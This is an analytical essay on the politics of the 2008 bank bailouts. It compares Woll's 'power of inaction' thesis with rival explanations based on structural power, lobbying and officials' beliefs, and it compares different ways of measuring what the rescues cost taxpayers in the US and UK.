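Woll paired countries that one would expect to behave alike. The United States and the United Kingdom both rely heavily on financial markets, and their banks had little tradition of acting together. In 2007 some American banks tried to set up a joint scheme to keep large banks supplied with cash. The attempt failed, apparently because most of the trouble was at Citibank (Thiemann, 2016, *The Power of Inaction or Elite Failure?*). In Britain, the banks with large international businesses had mostly escaped trouble and would not help the others, so the British Bankers' Association could not speak for the industry. Woll thinks the British government recognised this early and imposed its own terms.

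Neither the American nor the British banking industry organised, yet of the six countries' banks, the American ones got the mildest terms and the British ones the harshest. Woll's theory can allow for this, because she thinks a government whose banks won't cooperate does best to impose a plan. But the difference means that banks cannot count on inaction to get a good deal. Thiemann adds that this pair is the least useful for answering Woll's main question, because banks in neither country helped to fund or run the rescue.

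For the other four countries, Woll's 2016 article compares what each state promised in 2008 with what it had gained or lost by 2011.

| | France | Germany | Denmark | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial commitment, share of GDP | 18% | 25% | 256% | 328% |
| Who ran the rescue | State and banks together | State | Banks' own association, with state backing | State |
| Net gain or loss by 2011 | +€2.4bn | −€16.56bn | +€0.72bn | −€35.72bn |
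| The same, as a share of GDP | +0.1% | −0.7% | +0.3% | −22.3% |

The Danish and Irish plans relied on guarantees, which allowed a government to promise more than three times its country's annual GDP.

The managers of the big French banks work in Paris, and at the height of the crisis they talked every day, to one another and to regulators. They designed a joint company that borrowed on the markets and passed the money on to the banks, backed by the state and by the banks' own collateral. Taking state capital together also spared the weakest bank, probably Natixis, the stigma of taking it alone. Thiemann suggests that Natixis came close to insolvency. According to *Explaining Variations in Bailout Policies* (Barnes and Wilmarth 2016), Michel Pébéreau, the chairman of BNP Paribas, played a central part in designing the plan. The cooperation lasted until 2009, when the healthier banks refused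 a second round of capital.

German banks fall into three groups (commercial, cooperative and savings banks), each with its own associations. They had shared the cost of some early rescues, but the losses at IKB and Hypo Real Estate made them unwilling to continue. The savings banks refused to pay for what they saw as other people's gambling, although the regional banks linked to them had also lost heavily. In early October the government called the associations together to draw up a national plan. They agreed reluctantly and insisted that each bank be free to decide whether to take capital. Soon afterwards Ackermann of Deutsche Bank, who had taken part in the talks, made his remark about being ashamed to take public money. The government had to take over and wind down the failing banks itself.

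In Denmark, bankers and officials remembered the Nordic banking crisis of the early 1990s. The state had set up a guarantee fund in 1994, but the European Union objected to it as state aid, and in 2007 the banks replaced it with a fund of their own, the Private Contingency Association. When Roskilde Bank failed, the association and the central bank took it over together, which soon used up the association's money. But the association already existed, and in the autumn of 2008 the government and the Danish Bankers Association built the national rescue around it. The state guaranteed deposits without limit. In return, the banks paid substantial fees and contributed to a fund that would bear the first losses. Nine banks failed, but the state still made a small profit on the rescue.

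Ireland is as small as Denmark, and its bankers and politicians knew each other about as well, but nobody organized a joint rescue. The banks approached the government one at a time or in pairs. The government considered asking Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank to lend to Anglo Irish Bank, the weakest of the three, but dropped the idea. In recorded telephone calls, Anglo Irish executives said that help from other Irish banks would do harm, because investors would not think it sound. The government did not know how large the losses were when it guaranteed both depositors and senior bondholders. The guarantee pushed the state into a debt crisis, and Ireland eventually needed a bailout of more than $110 billion from the EU, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

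Woll attributes much of the difference between Denmark and Ireland to how their banks behaved. This is plausible for the fees, but I doubt that cooperation could have saved Ireland most of its €35.72 billion. All three major Irish banks needed help, so a Danish-style fund would have had no strong members to draw on. Denmark also let banks go bankrupt and "bailed in" senior debt, making those banks' lenders bear some of the losses, Woll said in a lecture reported by the Frankfurt research centre SAFE. Ireland protected such lenders, but a government can refuse to guarantee bondholders whether or not its banks are organised.

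Introducing a symposium on her book in the journal *Accounting, Economics and Law*, Woll (2016) writes that industry contributions help the public budget, but that a rescue run entirely by the state can also be cheap if the economy recovers quickly or the state earns a return on its shares. Moutot (2016), in *Power of Inaction or Ability to Learn in Action*, objects to judging rescues by their budget cost at all. He argues that if we judged them by how soon growth and investment recovered, the United States would rank first and Germany second, with France well behind.

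### Can a government refuse to swerve?

Jensen thinks Woll pays too little attention to governments that themselves tried not to act. On the weekend before Lehman Brothers failed, Paulson called together the heads of the big banks and told them there would be no public money. Woll attributes that weekend's failure to the banks' refusal to tie their fortunes together. But according to the memoirs Jensen cites, the banks were willing to share the risk on some of Lehman's worst assets. Nobody would buy the rest without a government guarantee, and the lack of one was among Darling's reasons for rejecting a takeover by Barclays. When bankruptcy became unavoidable, eleven international banks agreed to set up a $70 billion pool to lend to one another.

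The German finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, did better for a time. When Hypo Real Estate was collapsing in late September 2008, he summoned the heads of the private banks and then stayed away for two and a half days. An official later explained that the earlier the government turned up, the earlier the banks would ask it for money. In the resulting deal, the private banks and the European Central Bank supplied all the cash and the state gave only guarantees. The talks convinced the government that German banks did not have enough money to save the whole system, so it did not repeat the tactic for the national plan.

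Jensen therefore changes the payoffs in two ways. In a general panic the banks cannot save themselves even if they try, so the state loses if it stands aside. A joint rescue also calms investors and costs less overall.

| | State pays | State refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks pay** | 2, 3 | −5, −5 |
| **Banks refuse** | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |

The state now does better by paying, whether or not the banks do. The banks can predict this, so they refuse to pay and get 5, while the state loses 5. If they paid too, the state would be 8 better off and the banks 3 worse off. If the state gave the banks 4, for example, to take part, both sides would gain. Jensen interprets Paulson's cheap capital as a payment of this kind. Woll would rather the government imposed its own plan, because she thinks rewarding banks for cooperating encourages them to take risks.

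These numbers undermine Jensen's point about government threats. If the state always does better by paying, its threat to refuse is empty, and bankers who know this will wait. Lehman had just failed, and Steinbrück's absence presumably worked because the bankers were not sure how he saw the situation. After several rescues, they would have had less reason to doubt that he would pay.

### Is "inaction" the right word?

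Jensen also argues that the health of the leading banks is enough to explain all six cases. Banks cooperated in the United States, France and Denmark, where either nearly all the big banks or the dominant one was in trouble. They did not cooperate in Britain or Germany, where HSBC, Barclays and Deutsche Bank could manage alone, although Deutsche Bank had benefited from public money by receiving nearly $12 billion through the American rescue of AIG. In Ireland the two largest banks were short of cash, but the worst losses were at smaller lenders that they did not want to subsidise. If health alone explains the pattern, we cannot tell from six countries whether a tradition of cooperation matters.

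Woll partly invites this objection, because she too calls the health of the leading banks pivotal. She even says Denmark might have looked like Germany if Danske Bank, its largest, had been healthy. But France and Ireland fit Jensen's rule badly. BNP Paribas was in better condition than its French rivals and still helped to design the joint scheme. Thiemann suggests the bank valued its long relationship with the French state, which later helped it buy the Belgian bank Fortis. Barnes and Wilmarth point out that all three big Irish banks were desperate, which by that rule should have pushed them to cooperate. They think the banks expected a generous rescue because of their political influence.

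Reinke, who wrote the article on HSBC and Wells Fargo with Culpepper, objects that "inaction" hides what particular banks did. Some healthy banks refused state capital to keep the state from sharing in their future profits. Reinke therefore prefers a comparison to poker over the game of chicken, because in poker the player with the better cards often wins. By October 2008 nobody doubted that there would be a rescue, and the argument was over its terms.

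He also questions why a well-organised industry should be more willing to pay, since bankers who can agree to share a cost can also agree to refuse it. The German talks support his point, because the industry was organised enough to win a concession that made a joint rescue much less likely. Its associations jointly insisted on voluntary capital, which allowed Deutsche Bank to stay out.

Thiemann thinks that in some countries nobody was exercising power. Bankers may fail to organise because they don't trust one another or don't know how bad things are, and from the outside this looks the same as a deliberate refusal. He calls this elite failure. His main evidence is that close ties between bankers and officials seem to have helped the state in France, while the Irish government's ignorance was ruinous. Moutot similarly says that inaction can come from ignorance, which is the opposite of power.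 I find this explanation more convincing than Woll's for Ireland. Executives who turn down help because they expect it to frighten investors are making a judgement about markets, and the state ended up rescuing two of the three banks after losses that nearly destroyed them. The explanation is less convincing for Germany, where Deutsche Bank knew what it was refusing.

Woll replied in the same issue, in *A Rejoinder by the Author*. She accepts that her game metaphor has limits but maintains, against Reinke and Jensen, that the game covers the government's strategy. She firmly rejects Jensen's view that healthy banks alone can explain the six cases. She concedes to Thiemann and Moutot that legal and institutional differences add to the explanation.

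### One bank or the whole industry

The two theories are closer than their titles suggest. Woll writes that if the most important banks "can shift their activities elsewhere, the joint enterprise will fall apart", which is close to saying that they have a good outside option. But the theories explain what happened in Germany and Britain differently, so they imply different outcomes if the banks had been different.

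| | Culpepper and Reinke | Woll |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Deutsche Bank could refuse because it earned most of its revenue abroad. With a healthy but purely domestic bank in its place, the government could have forced everyone to join. | The three groups of banks could not agree on who should pay. A domestic leading bank would not have solved this. |
| United Kingdom | HSBC defeated a plan to put state capital into every large bank. Without HSBC, the government could have insisted. | The industry was too divided to offer a joint rescue, so the government imposed one. Losing HSBC would have changed little. |

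The French bailout fits Woll's account better than Culpepper and Reinke's, because BNP Paribas joined even though it earned more than half its revenue abroad. Culpepper and Reinke better explain the American bailout, where banks had no tradition of acting together but nine of them signed up in one afternoon because their regulators could hurt them. Woll says that the American industry refused to organise. That is true of paying for one another's losses, but it leaves out how quickly the banks obeyed their regulators.

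They also judge the British outcome differently. Woll thinks the harsh terms show that the state acted decisively, while Culpepper and Reinke think it failed to get its strongest banks into the scheme. I think both views are right, because Woll is looking at what RBS had to accept and Culpepper and Reinke are looking at what HSBC avoided.

Woll and Culpepper and Reinke also disagree about the facts. Woll says that the British government did not push for a collective response from the industry, while Culpepper and Reinke say that it wanted every large bank to take part. Both could be true if ministers wanted all the banks in a state scheme but never asked them to fund one of their own. Treasury and Bank of England papers from the first week of October 2008 should show whether officials approached the British Bankers' Association about a joint fund, and whether they dropped compulsory state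 capital before or after HSBC refused it. If they dropped it before, HSBC's threat to sue mattered much less than Culpepper and Reinke believe.

For Germany, the minutes of the October meeting with the associations would help test Woll's account. If Deutsche Bank demanded the voluntary clause and the others would have accepted compulsion, one bank with business elsewhere broke the scheme. If the savings and cooperative banks also demanded the clause, or refused to contribute whatever Deutsche Bank did, Woll's account is stronger. Ackermann's remark cannot settle this, because he made it after the associations had won the clause.

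## Two other explanations: lobbying, and what officials believed

Woll disagrees with Culpepper and Reinke on much, but all three explain the rescues by the bargaining positions of banks and governments in 2008. Many people who watched the American rescue had a simpler explanation, that Wall Street was benefiting from the influence it had spent decades buying in Washington. Other political scientists think a bank's importance gives it power over a government only if officials believe hurting the bank would hurt the economy.

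### How Wall Street may have bought its influence

The best-known argument about influence is in *13 Bankers* (2010), by Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and James Kwak. They compare American banks to the oligarchies of some emerging economies, where a few business groups grow rich through their influence over the government and then leave it with their losses. They think the banks gained this influence through lobbying, campaign contributions and the movement of people between Wall Street and the Treasury, and by persuading politicians of both parties that large, lightly regulated banks were good for the country. The assets of the six largest banks grew from less than a fifth of annual US output in the mid-1990s to more than three-fifths by 2009. Johnson and Kwak wanted to limit any one bank's assets to 4 per cent of output.

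In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson explain how an industry can get its way without a visible win, through a process they call drift. Markets change, the old rules stop working, and an organised industry only has to stop Congress from writing new ones. Blocking a law is easier than passing one because a bill can fail at many stages. If they are right, most of the banks' lobbying successes came before 2008, when few voters were paying attention.

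Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, tested part of this argument on mortgages by combining lobbying records with data on almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas between 1999 and 2007. They identified lenders that had lobbied on bills about mortgage lending or the sale of loans to investors. Citigroup, for example, spent $3 million in the first half of 2002 lobbying on related matters and on a bill against predatory lending, which never became law.

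The lenders that lobbied made larger loans relative to their borrowers' incomes. The average loan in the data was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income, and the lobbying lenders' loans were larger by 0.15 times income. For a borrower earning $50,000, that is an extra $7,500 on a loan of about $98,500. Lenders that spent more on lobbying also sold on a larger share of their loans. In areas where the lobbying lenders had grown fastest relative to their competitors, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. Lenders that lobbied only on other financial subjects did not make larger loans, so the pattern does not seem to come from a general habit of lobbying.

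Igan and colleagues warn against concluding that lobbying caused the risky lending. Lenders that already made risky loans had the most to lose from stricter rules, so they had more reason to lobby. They may also have believed their loans were safe, though the evidence is somewhat against this, because a lender confident in its loans would tend to keep them. Igan and colleagues also report that 93 per cent of bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 failed. This is little evidence of drift without a comparison to other bills, because most bills of every kind fail in Congress.

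### Which banks got the money

Igan and colleagues also found that lobbying lenders were 7 per cent more likely to be bailed out. They seem to mean percentage points, since they compare this figure with the share of all lenders that were bailed out, which was less than 1 per cent. Lobbying lenders got almost 60 per cent of the money. Bank size may explain much of that share, because the largest banks lobby most and are also the hardest to let fail. The 7 per cent estimate, however, controls for size.

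*The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) looks more closely at the decisions on individual banks, using company filings to work out which of 529 listed firms applied for capital from the US Treasury. Regulators approved 337 of the 424 applicants, or about 80 per cent. Firms with political connections were no more likely than others to apply, but they were more likely to be approved. The table gives the effect of each kind of connection, after allowing for the firm's size and financial health.

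| Connection | Share of firms that had it | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| A director with a past or present job at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 30% | 9.1 percentage points |
| A head office in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | 23% | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying on finance, banking or bankruptcy | 7% | 7.6 points for a one-standard-deviation rise in spending |
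| Campaign contributions to members of those subcommittees | 5% | 5.0 points for a one-standard-deviation rise |

The lobbying and contribution results rest on only about 36 and 27 firms respectively, so they are less secure than the other two.

The government's investments in connected banks did worse than its other investments. If these banks had succeeded for a good reason, such as being able to give officials better information about their condition, the investments should have done better. Compared with the least connected recipients, the returns of the most connected fell by 1.4 percentage points a quarter after the programme, relative to the stock market. The two groups had not differed significantly before. OneUnited, a bank in Boston, received about $12 million in December 2008, although its regulator had recently ordered it to stop poor lending practices. Barney Frank, who chaired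 the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged adding a provision to the bailout law to help it. The bank missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

Duchin and Sosyura also looked at connections that should not have helped. A firm gained little from having donated to candidates who lost in 2008, or from being based in the district of someone who had already left the committee. This makes it less likely that connected firms simply had some other advantage.

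Vukovic (2021) argues in *The politics of bailouts* that the earlier studies do not show cause and effect, because risky banks may both lobby more and need more help. He therefore used the congressional elections of November 2008, held while the Treasury was handing out the money. The result is close to random when a candidate wins by less than one percentage point, so banks connected to narrow winners should otherwise resemble banks connected to narrow losers. He found that a narrow win for a connected politician increased the bank's bailout by about 13 per cent on average. His sample includes only banks that received money, so it cannot show whether connections got a bank into the programme. Li (2013) found that connections did improve a bank's chances, but that the capital still increased lending. Political favouritism may therefore have wasted some of the money without making the programme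 useless.

### Why lobbying does not explain the terms

Because these studies compare only American banks, they cannot explain why two governments offered different terms. Duchin and Sosyura also leave out the giant firms that took the first $125 billion, which they suspected would have received money regardless of political connections. The banks they did study were all offered the same dividend and warrant terms, so a well-placed director could help a bank get into the program but could not get it a cheaper deal.

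The influence account also fits poorly with the differences between countries. Judging by the totals that Igan and colleagues give, American finance, insurance and property firms spent more than $500 million on lobbying per two-year election cycle. Britain had no register of lobbying spending in 2008, so an exact comparison is impossible, but American banks almost certainly spent far more than British ones. Yet the US Treasury drove the harder bargain with healthy banks, making them take capital and give it warrants. Woll thinks that taxpayers elsewhere got a better deal than American ones, but also concludes that differences in lobbying cannot explain the variation between countries.

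Someone who blames influence can reply that the American terms were very generous to weak banks such as Citigroup, whose chief executive kept his job. Vukovic notes that the heads of the eight largest firms met regularly with Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then at the New York Federal Reserve, while officials were drafting the programme. These meetings probably affected what Paulson thought was reasonable. But he also needed cheap terms to keep the strong banks in the programme, and influence does not explain why he threatened Wells Fargo.

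Lobbying may have done more to shape what officials believed than to win favours during the crisis. In *Opportunity lost*, Froud, Moran and colleagues describe how British politicians came to see the City of London, the country's financial centre, as the goose that laid the golden egg. Lobbyists and public relations firms promoted the idea, and it suited a government that relied on the City for tax revenue. Froud and colleagues think it was mostly fantasy. Through fifteen years of boom, finance never directly employed more than a million people, and perhaps half a million more depended on it for work.

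### Whether officials believe the threat

Bell and Hindmoor (2017), in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, argue that banks have to persuade people in order to turn their economic importance into power. When a bank warns that a new rule will reduce lending, whether a minister believes it depends on how he thinks banks work. Two ministers with identical banking systems could therefore respond differently to the same warning.

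Bell and Hindmoor's main evidence is the history of bank capital in Britain. In the nineteenth century British banks typically held capital worth about 30 per cent of their assets. The figure fell to 5.5 per cent by the late 1970s and 2.5 per cent just before the crisis. (The National Audit Office's range of four to nine per cent presumably rests on a more generous measure.) *Taming the City?* (2015) attributes the City's strength before 2008 partly to officials' confidence in efficient markets. Regulators who trusted markets to price risk correctly saw little need for banks to hold much capital against mistakes.

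International rules made the decline easier by measuring capital against risk-weighted assets, which count an apparently safe loan at only part of its value. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets that count as £40 billion after weighting. Before the crisis, the rules required core equity, the most reliable kind of capital, of 2 per cent of the weighted figure, or £0.8 billion. A loss of less than 1 per cent of the bank's assets could use that up. In 2010 the new international agreement, Basel III, proposed a minimum of 4.5 per cent plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, or £2.8 billion for this bank. It also proposed a leverage ratio, which required capital of 3 per cent of unweighted assets. By 2015 British banks held core equity of over 11 per cent of weighted assets, which would be more than £4.4 billion for this bank.

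The banks fought these increases by arguing that they would reduce lending during a recession. Angela Knight, who ran the British Bankers' Association, said in 2010 that a bank could not hold more capital and still lend as much. An international lobby group estimated that two percentage points of extra capital would eliminate nine million jobs in the eurozone, the United States and Japan. Ministers took this seriously at first. Lord Mandelson, the business secretary, and George Osborne, who became Chancellor that year, warned that stricter rules could harm the recovery.

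Economists at the Bank of England replied that the banks were misdescribing capital, which is money from shareholders that a bank can lend. In a hypothetical example, a bank makes £100 of loans at 5 per cent, using £96 borrowed at 4.5 per cent and £4 from shareholders. It pays £4.32 in interest and keeps £0.68, a 17 per cent return for shareholders. The regulator then requires £8 of capital. The bank sells £4 of new shares, repays £4 of debt and still has £100 of loans, so Knight's claim was wrong. Its interest bill falls to £4.14, and the £0.86 left over gives shareholders a 10.75 per cent return on their £8.

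The banks' better argument was that shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the shareholders insisted on 17 per cent, the bank would have to charge 5.5 per cent on its loans instead of 5. But their shares would be safer, because a £1 loss would cost them an eighth of their stake instead of a quarter, so they should accept a lower return. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that under ideal conditions the return they accept would fall just enough to leave the bank's total funding cost unchanged. Conditions are not ideal, partly because lenders charge a bank less when they expect the state to rescue it. Bank of England officials regarded this as a hidden subsidy. Losing it would cost the bank money, but taxpayers would no longer bear the risk.

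The officials who made this argument then gained the power to act on it. In 2011 the government set up the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England, which gained full legal powers in 2013. The committee did not have to consult the banks, and ministers could not veto its decisions. In 2012 Britain refused to accept European rules that would have limited how much capital it could demand from banks, and won an exemption. In March 2013 the committee told British banks to raise another £27 billion. Vince Cable, the business secretary, complained about a "capital Taliban" at the Bank. By then the banks had stopped claiming that higher requirements would reduce lending.

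### Had the banks become weaker?

Officials might have changed policy without changing their beliefs, because banks had become less important. Bell and Hindmoor test this by looking at how much the economy relied on banks before and after the crisis. Finance made up 8.3 per cent of output before 2008, and finance and related professional services made up 12 per cent in 2015. The second category is wider, so the figures don't show growth, but they give no sign of a collapse either. Loans still funded most business investment. If banks mattered about as much as before but lost an argument they had been winning, a change in the government's beliefs and institutions probably explains the loss.

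This is reasonable, but it overlooks ways the banks had become weaker. The state owned most of RBS and a large part of Lloyds, and neither could credibly threaten to leave the country. Voters were also angry, especially after the 2012 Libor scandal revealed that banks had manipulated a benchmark interest rate. Bell and Hindmoor admit that it is hard to separate the effect of new ideas from that of public anger.

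By 2015 the anger had faded. Osborne called for an end to "banker bashing", and HSBC and Standard Chartered repeated their threats to move abroad. The government cut the bank levy, a tax on banks' borrowing, but left the capital rules alone, which suggests that anger was not all that kept the rules in place. Culpepper and Reinke's theory helps to explain the cut, because the levy covered the worldwide borrowing of banks with a British head office, and HSBC could have escaped most of it by leaving. Leaving would also have loosened British control over HSBC's capital, but the threat did not get the capital rules relaxed. This may be because the Bank of England set those rules and no longer believed the banks, while the Treasury set the levy.

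Culpepper and Reinke could object that beliefs, unlike threats made in a meeting, are hard to observe. A minister who says that higher capital will reduce lending may believe it, or may be giving a respectable reason for helping the City. Bank of England officials also had something to gain, since their argument justified giving the Bank more power. If the only evidence that officials changed their minds is that they changed the policy, the explanation is circular. Bell and Hindmoor partly avoid this problem, because officials were publicly attacking the banks' argument in 2011, more than a year before the £27 billion demand. Bell and Hindmoor also interviewed Andrew Haldane, the Bank's director for financial stability, who said the Bank had wanted Basel III's minimum ratios to be much higher.

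Culpepper also accused Bell and Hindmoor of making the distinction between structural and instrumental power useless. They replied that the two are different but often work together, because banks lobby officials partly to convince them of how much the economy depends on banks. This seems right, though it makes it harder to say how much of the City's influence before 2008 came from each.

Neither the capital dispute nor the levy shows what officials believed in October 2008. Paulson's team clearly thought healthy American banks would give in. If British officials overestimated the harm HSBC could do, that belief helped HSBC as much as its foreign profits did. Culpepper's account allows for such mistakes.

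### Ring-fencing

A British law of December 2013 also required banks to put their everyday retail business in a separate subsidiary that could not trade most securities and derivatives. Under this reform, known as ring-fencing, the part that held people's deposits could carry on if the trading business failed. HSBC and Standard Chartered threatened to move their headquarters to Asia, and Barclays suggested it might move its investment bank to New York.

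In *The politics of bank structural reform* (2020), Howarth and James compare this with France and Germany. François Hollande had campaigned for the French presidency in 2012 by calling finance his main adversary and promising to split up the banks. Yet both countries adopted much weaker laws, which restricted only a narrow range of trading with the banks' own money. In Germany, the law seemed likely to affect only Deutsche Bank, and only slightly.

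Officials' beliefs explain some of the difference. The governor of the Bank of France said that a stricter split would be against the national interest, while Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted to separate the two businesses completely. But Howarth and James put more weight on who controlled the discussion. The British government gave the question to an independent commission, where the banks had less access than they had to ministers. A consumer group, Which?, had already helped put ring-fencing on the agenda, and the Liberal Democrats pressed for it from inside the governing coalition. British banks also disagreed with each other. Lloyds supported ring-fencing because most of its business would be inside the fence anyway, while the large French and German banks opposed reform together. Public anger was high in all three countries, so it cannot alone explain why only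 Britain acted.

HSBC's defeat over ring-fencing does not necessarily count against Culpepper and Reinke, even though the bank had the same foreign profits as in 2008. Ring-fencing mainly concerned HSBC's business in Britain, and moving its headquarters abroad would not have freed its British retail bank from the rule.

Bell and Hindmoor do not regard these reforms as a general victory for the state. *The Ideational Shaping of State Power and Capacity* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2014) argues that British and American leaders won prominent battles with the banks while still believing that their economies needed a large, complex financial sector. Officials stopped accepting the banks' claims about capital, but they did not question whether their countries should have so much banking. Regulators are therefore at a lasting disadvantage, because they oversee a system that keeps changing and that their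 own governments want to keep large. Banks can respond to a strict rule by inventing products it does not cover, or by moving risk to lightly regulated firms outside the banking system.

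## What the rescues cost taxpayers, and why the estimates differ

Culpepper and Reinke argue that the US government got a better deal than the British government because it made healthy banks take part in its bailout and so shared in their recovery. Using figures from 2012 and 2013, they put the US gain on financial firms at $8–10 billion and the British loss at £12 billion. The British government also had a book loss of £32 billion on RBS and Lloyds, up from £18 billion a year after the rescue. A book loss is the difference between what the government paid for its shares and their lower current value, so it can still shrink before the shares are sold.

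Both governments have now recovered all they are going to recover. Yet published figures for the American rescue still range from a small profit to a cost of about $500 billion. According to *No More Bailouts* (Epstein and Jarsulic, 2026), the government and the Federal Reserve used as much as $29 trillion. That figure measures support, not losses. If a central bank lends $10 billion overnight and renews the loan every night for a month, its lending can be counted as $300 billion, but it loses nothing if the borrower repays. The other figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

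### One investment, three answers

Suppose a government pays $100 for preference shares in a troubled bank. The shares pay a dividend of $5 a year, and private investors would pay only $78 for them that day. After three years the bank buys them back for $100. Suppose the government also guarantees $100 that the bank borrows for three years, charges the bank 1 per cent a year for the guarantee, and never has to pay out.

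Cash accounting compares the money that went out with the money that came back. If the government paid $100 and received $115 plus $3 in fees, it made $18. Borrowing the $100 at 2 per cent would have cost it $6 in interest, but popular tallies usually ignore that.

Market valuation compares what the government paid for the shares with what they were worth on the day it bought them. By this measure it overpaid by $22, even though the bank later repaid it. If investors thought the bank had a one in four chance of collapsing and paying nothing, the shares would return $86.25 on average, and an investor who wanted about 3.5 per cent a year for waiting and taking the risk would pay about $78. The government was repaid because its bank happened to survive.

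A subsidy measure also counts the value of the guarantee to the bank. Suppose a bank borrows $100 for three years and pays a fee of 1 percentage point a year for the guarantee. If lenders would have charged 3 points more a year without it, the bank saves 2 points a year after the fee, or about $6 over the three years.

| Method | The shares | The guarantee | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
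| Cash accounting | $15 of dividends | $3 of fees | $18 gain |
| Market valuation | $22 overpaid | Not counted | $22 loss |
| Subsidy measure | $22 overpaid | $6 undercharged | $28 loss |

In *The financial crisis bailouts*, the economist Deborah Lucas (2019) argues that cash accounting is the wrong way to measure a bailout's cost because it ignores how long the government waited for its money and the risk of a worse outcome. She would use the market price, because taxpayers bear the losses if the bank fails, probably during a slump, when they can least afford them.

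The shares may have been worth more to the government than to anyone else in October 2008, when market prices arguably reflected panic. The government could avoid the cost of selling in a panic by holding the shares, and its purchase might help end the panic. It still took a risk, because nobody knew then that the panic would end.

For most loans and guarantees, US budget law has officials estimate the payments they expect, allowing for defaults, and discount them at the Treasury's own borrowing rate. This leaves out any charge for bearing the risk. At a 2 per cent rate, the shares in the example would cost the government about $18.50 instead of $22. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* still gives costs both with and without a charge for risk. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas 2024) argues that governments continue to under-report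 these costs.

### Money out and money back

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, has tracked the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) since it began. According to CBO's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program*, the Treasury got its last investment back in September 2023 and the whole programme cost $31 billion. The breakdown in CBO (2024) shows that the banks were not responsible for that loss.

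| Part of TARP | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Capital Purchase Program (the bank shares announced in October 2008) | $16bn gain |
| Other support for financial firms | $7bn loss |
| Investment partnerships to revive securities markets | $3bn gain |
| Car industry | $12bn loss |
| Help for mortgage borrowers | $31bn loss |

The $9 billion net gain on financial firms falls within Culpepper and Reinke's range, but it includes a large loss on the insurer AIG. *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*, published in 2014 by the CRFB, a Washington budget group, showed a $15 billion loss on AIG and an $8 billion gain on extra support for Citigroup and Bank of America.

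The CBO first estimated that the whole programme would cost $356 billion, according to HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict*. The estimate fell to $109 billion by February 2010, in CBO's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), and to $25 billion nine months later, in CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), mostly because the firms recovered and the Treasury decided not to spend some of the money. Lucas points out that the law required the CBO to use market-based values, but that it came to report realised losses on a cash basis and still called them costs. The $31 billion "subsidy cost" is therefore closer to the first line of the worked example than to the last.

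Culpepper and Reinke report that warrants from the nine largest banks raised over $4 billion, about a quarter of the $16 billion American gain. Wells Fargo, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs, which did not need the capital, paid $3 billion of this according to the article's text, although its summary table attributes the whole $4 billion to them. The three banks had received $60 billion in total, so their warrants earned the government about 5 cents for each dollar it invested in them.

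The British government sold its last shares in RBS, by then renamed NatWest, at the end of May 2025. By the Treasury's count, the government had put £45.5 billion into the bank, including a second, larger injection in 2009. It got back about £35 billion in share sales, dividends and fees, a loss of about £10.5 billion. The government sold its last Lloyds shares in 2017, having recovered about £21.2 billion on an investment of £20.3 billion.

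Britain lost about £9.6 billion on the two banks while the United States made $9 billion on its financial firms, so the American deal still looks better on a cash basis. The British result is worse after allowing for the delay in getting the money back. If the £35 billion from RBS came back ten years after the rescue on average, and the government could borrow at 3 per cent, it was worth only about £26 billion at the time of the rescue. The loss on RBS would then be nearly £20 billion.

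Culpepper and Reinke are right that a government does better when strong banks take part, but most of Britain's loss came from owning a very bad bank, RBS, rather than from HSBC's refusal. If HSBC had taken £10 billion on the American terms for three years, and its warrants had done as well as those of the three healthy American banks, the Treasury would have received £1.5 billion in dividends and about £0.5 billion for the warrants. Barclays, on the same terms, might have added another £2 billion. The total of £4 billion is less than half of what the government lost on RBS.

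The type of share a government bought also affected the cost to taxpayers. A government holding preference shares gets its money back once the bank recovers enough to repay them, even if the bank is worth far less than before. Britain mostly held ordinary shares in RBS, and their value depended on how much of the bank's business survived. RBS needed ordinary capital, so the Treasury could not easily have relied on preference shares instead.

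The cut-off date can also change the result. Culpepper and Reinke put Germany's loss at $55 billion by 2012, more than twice Woll's figure for 2011, though France ranks above Germany in both estimates.

### What the shares were worth on the day

Paulson told the public in October 2008 that buying bank shares was "an investment, not an expenditure". The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee TARP and which Elizabeth Warren chaired, tested that claim in *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009). For the report, the valuation firm Duff & Phelps priced the ten largest purchases of 2008. Nobody traded these shares, so the firm used several methods to estimate what similar securities would have sold for just after each announcement. The estimates therefore already included the help investors expected the rescue to give the banks.

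| Firm | Treasury paid | Estimated worth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $25bn | $23.2bn | 7% |
| JP Morgan | $25bn | $20.6bn | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | $10bn | $7.5bn | 25% |
| Citigroup, October | $25bn | $15.5bn | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | $10bn | $5.8bn | 42% |
| Citigroup, November | $20bn | $10.0bn | 50% |
| AIG | $40bn | $14.8bn | 63% |

The Treasury got about $78 of value for each $100 it put into the eight firms that valuers studied in its scheme for healthy banks. It got $41 for each $100 it put into AIG and the second rescue of Citigroup. The Congressional Oversight Panel applied the average for healthy banks to the smaller purchases that the valuers had not studied, and concluded that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 for assets worth $176 billion.

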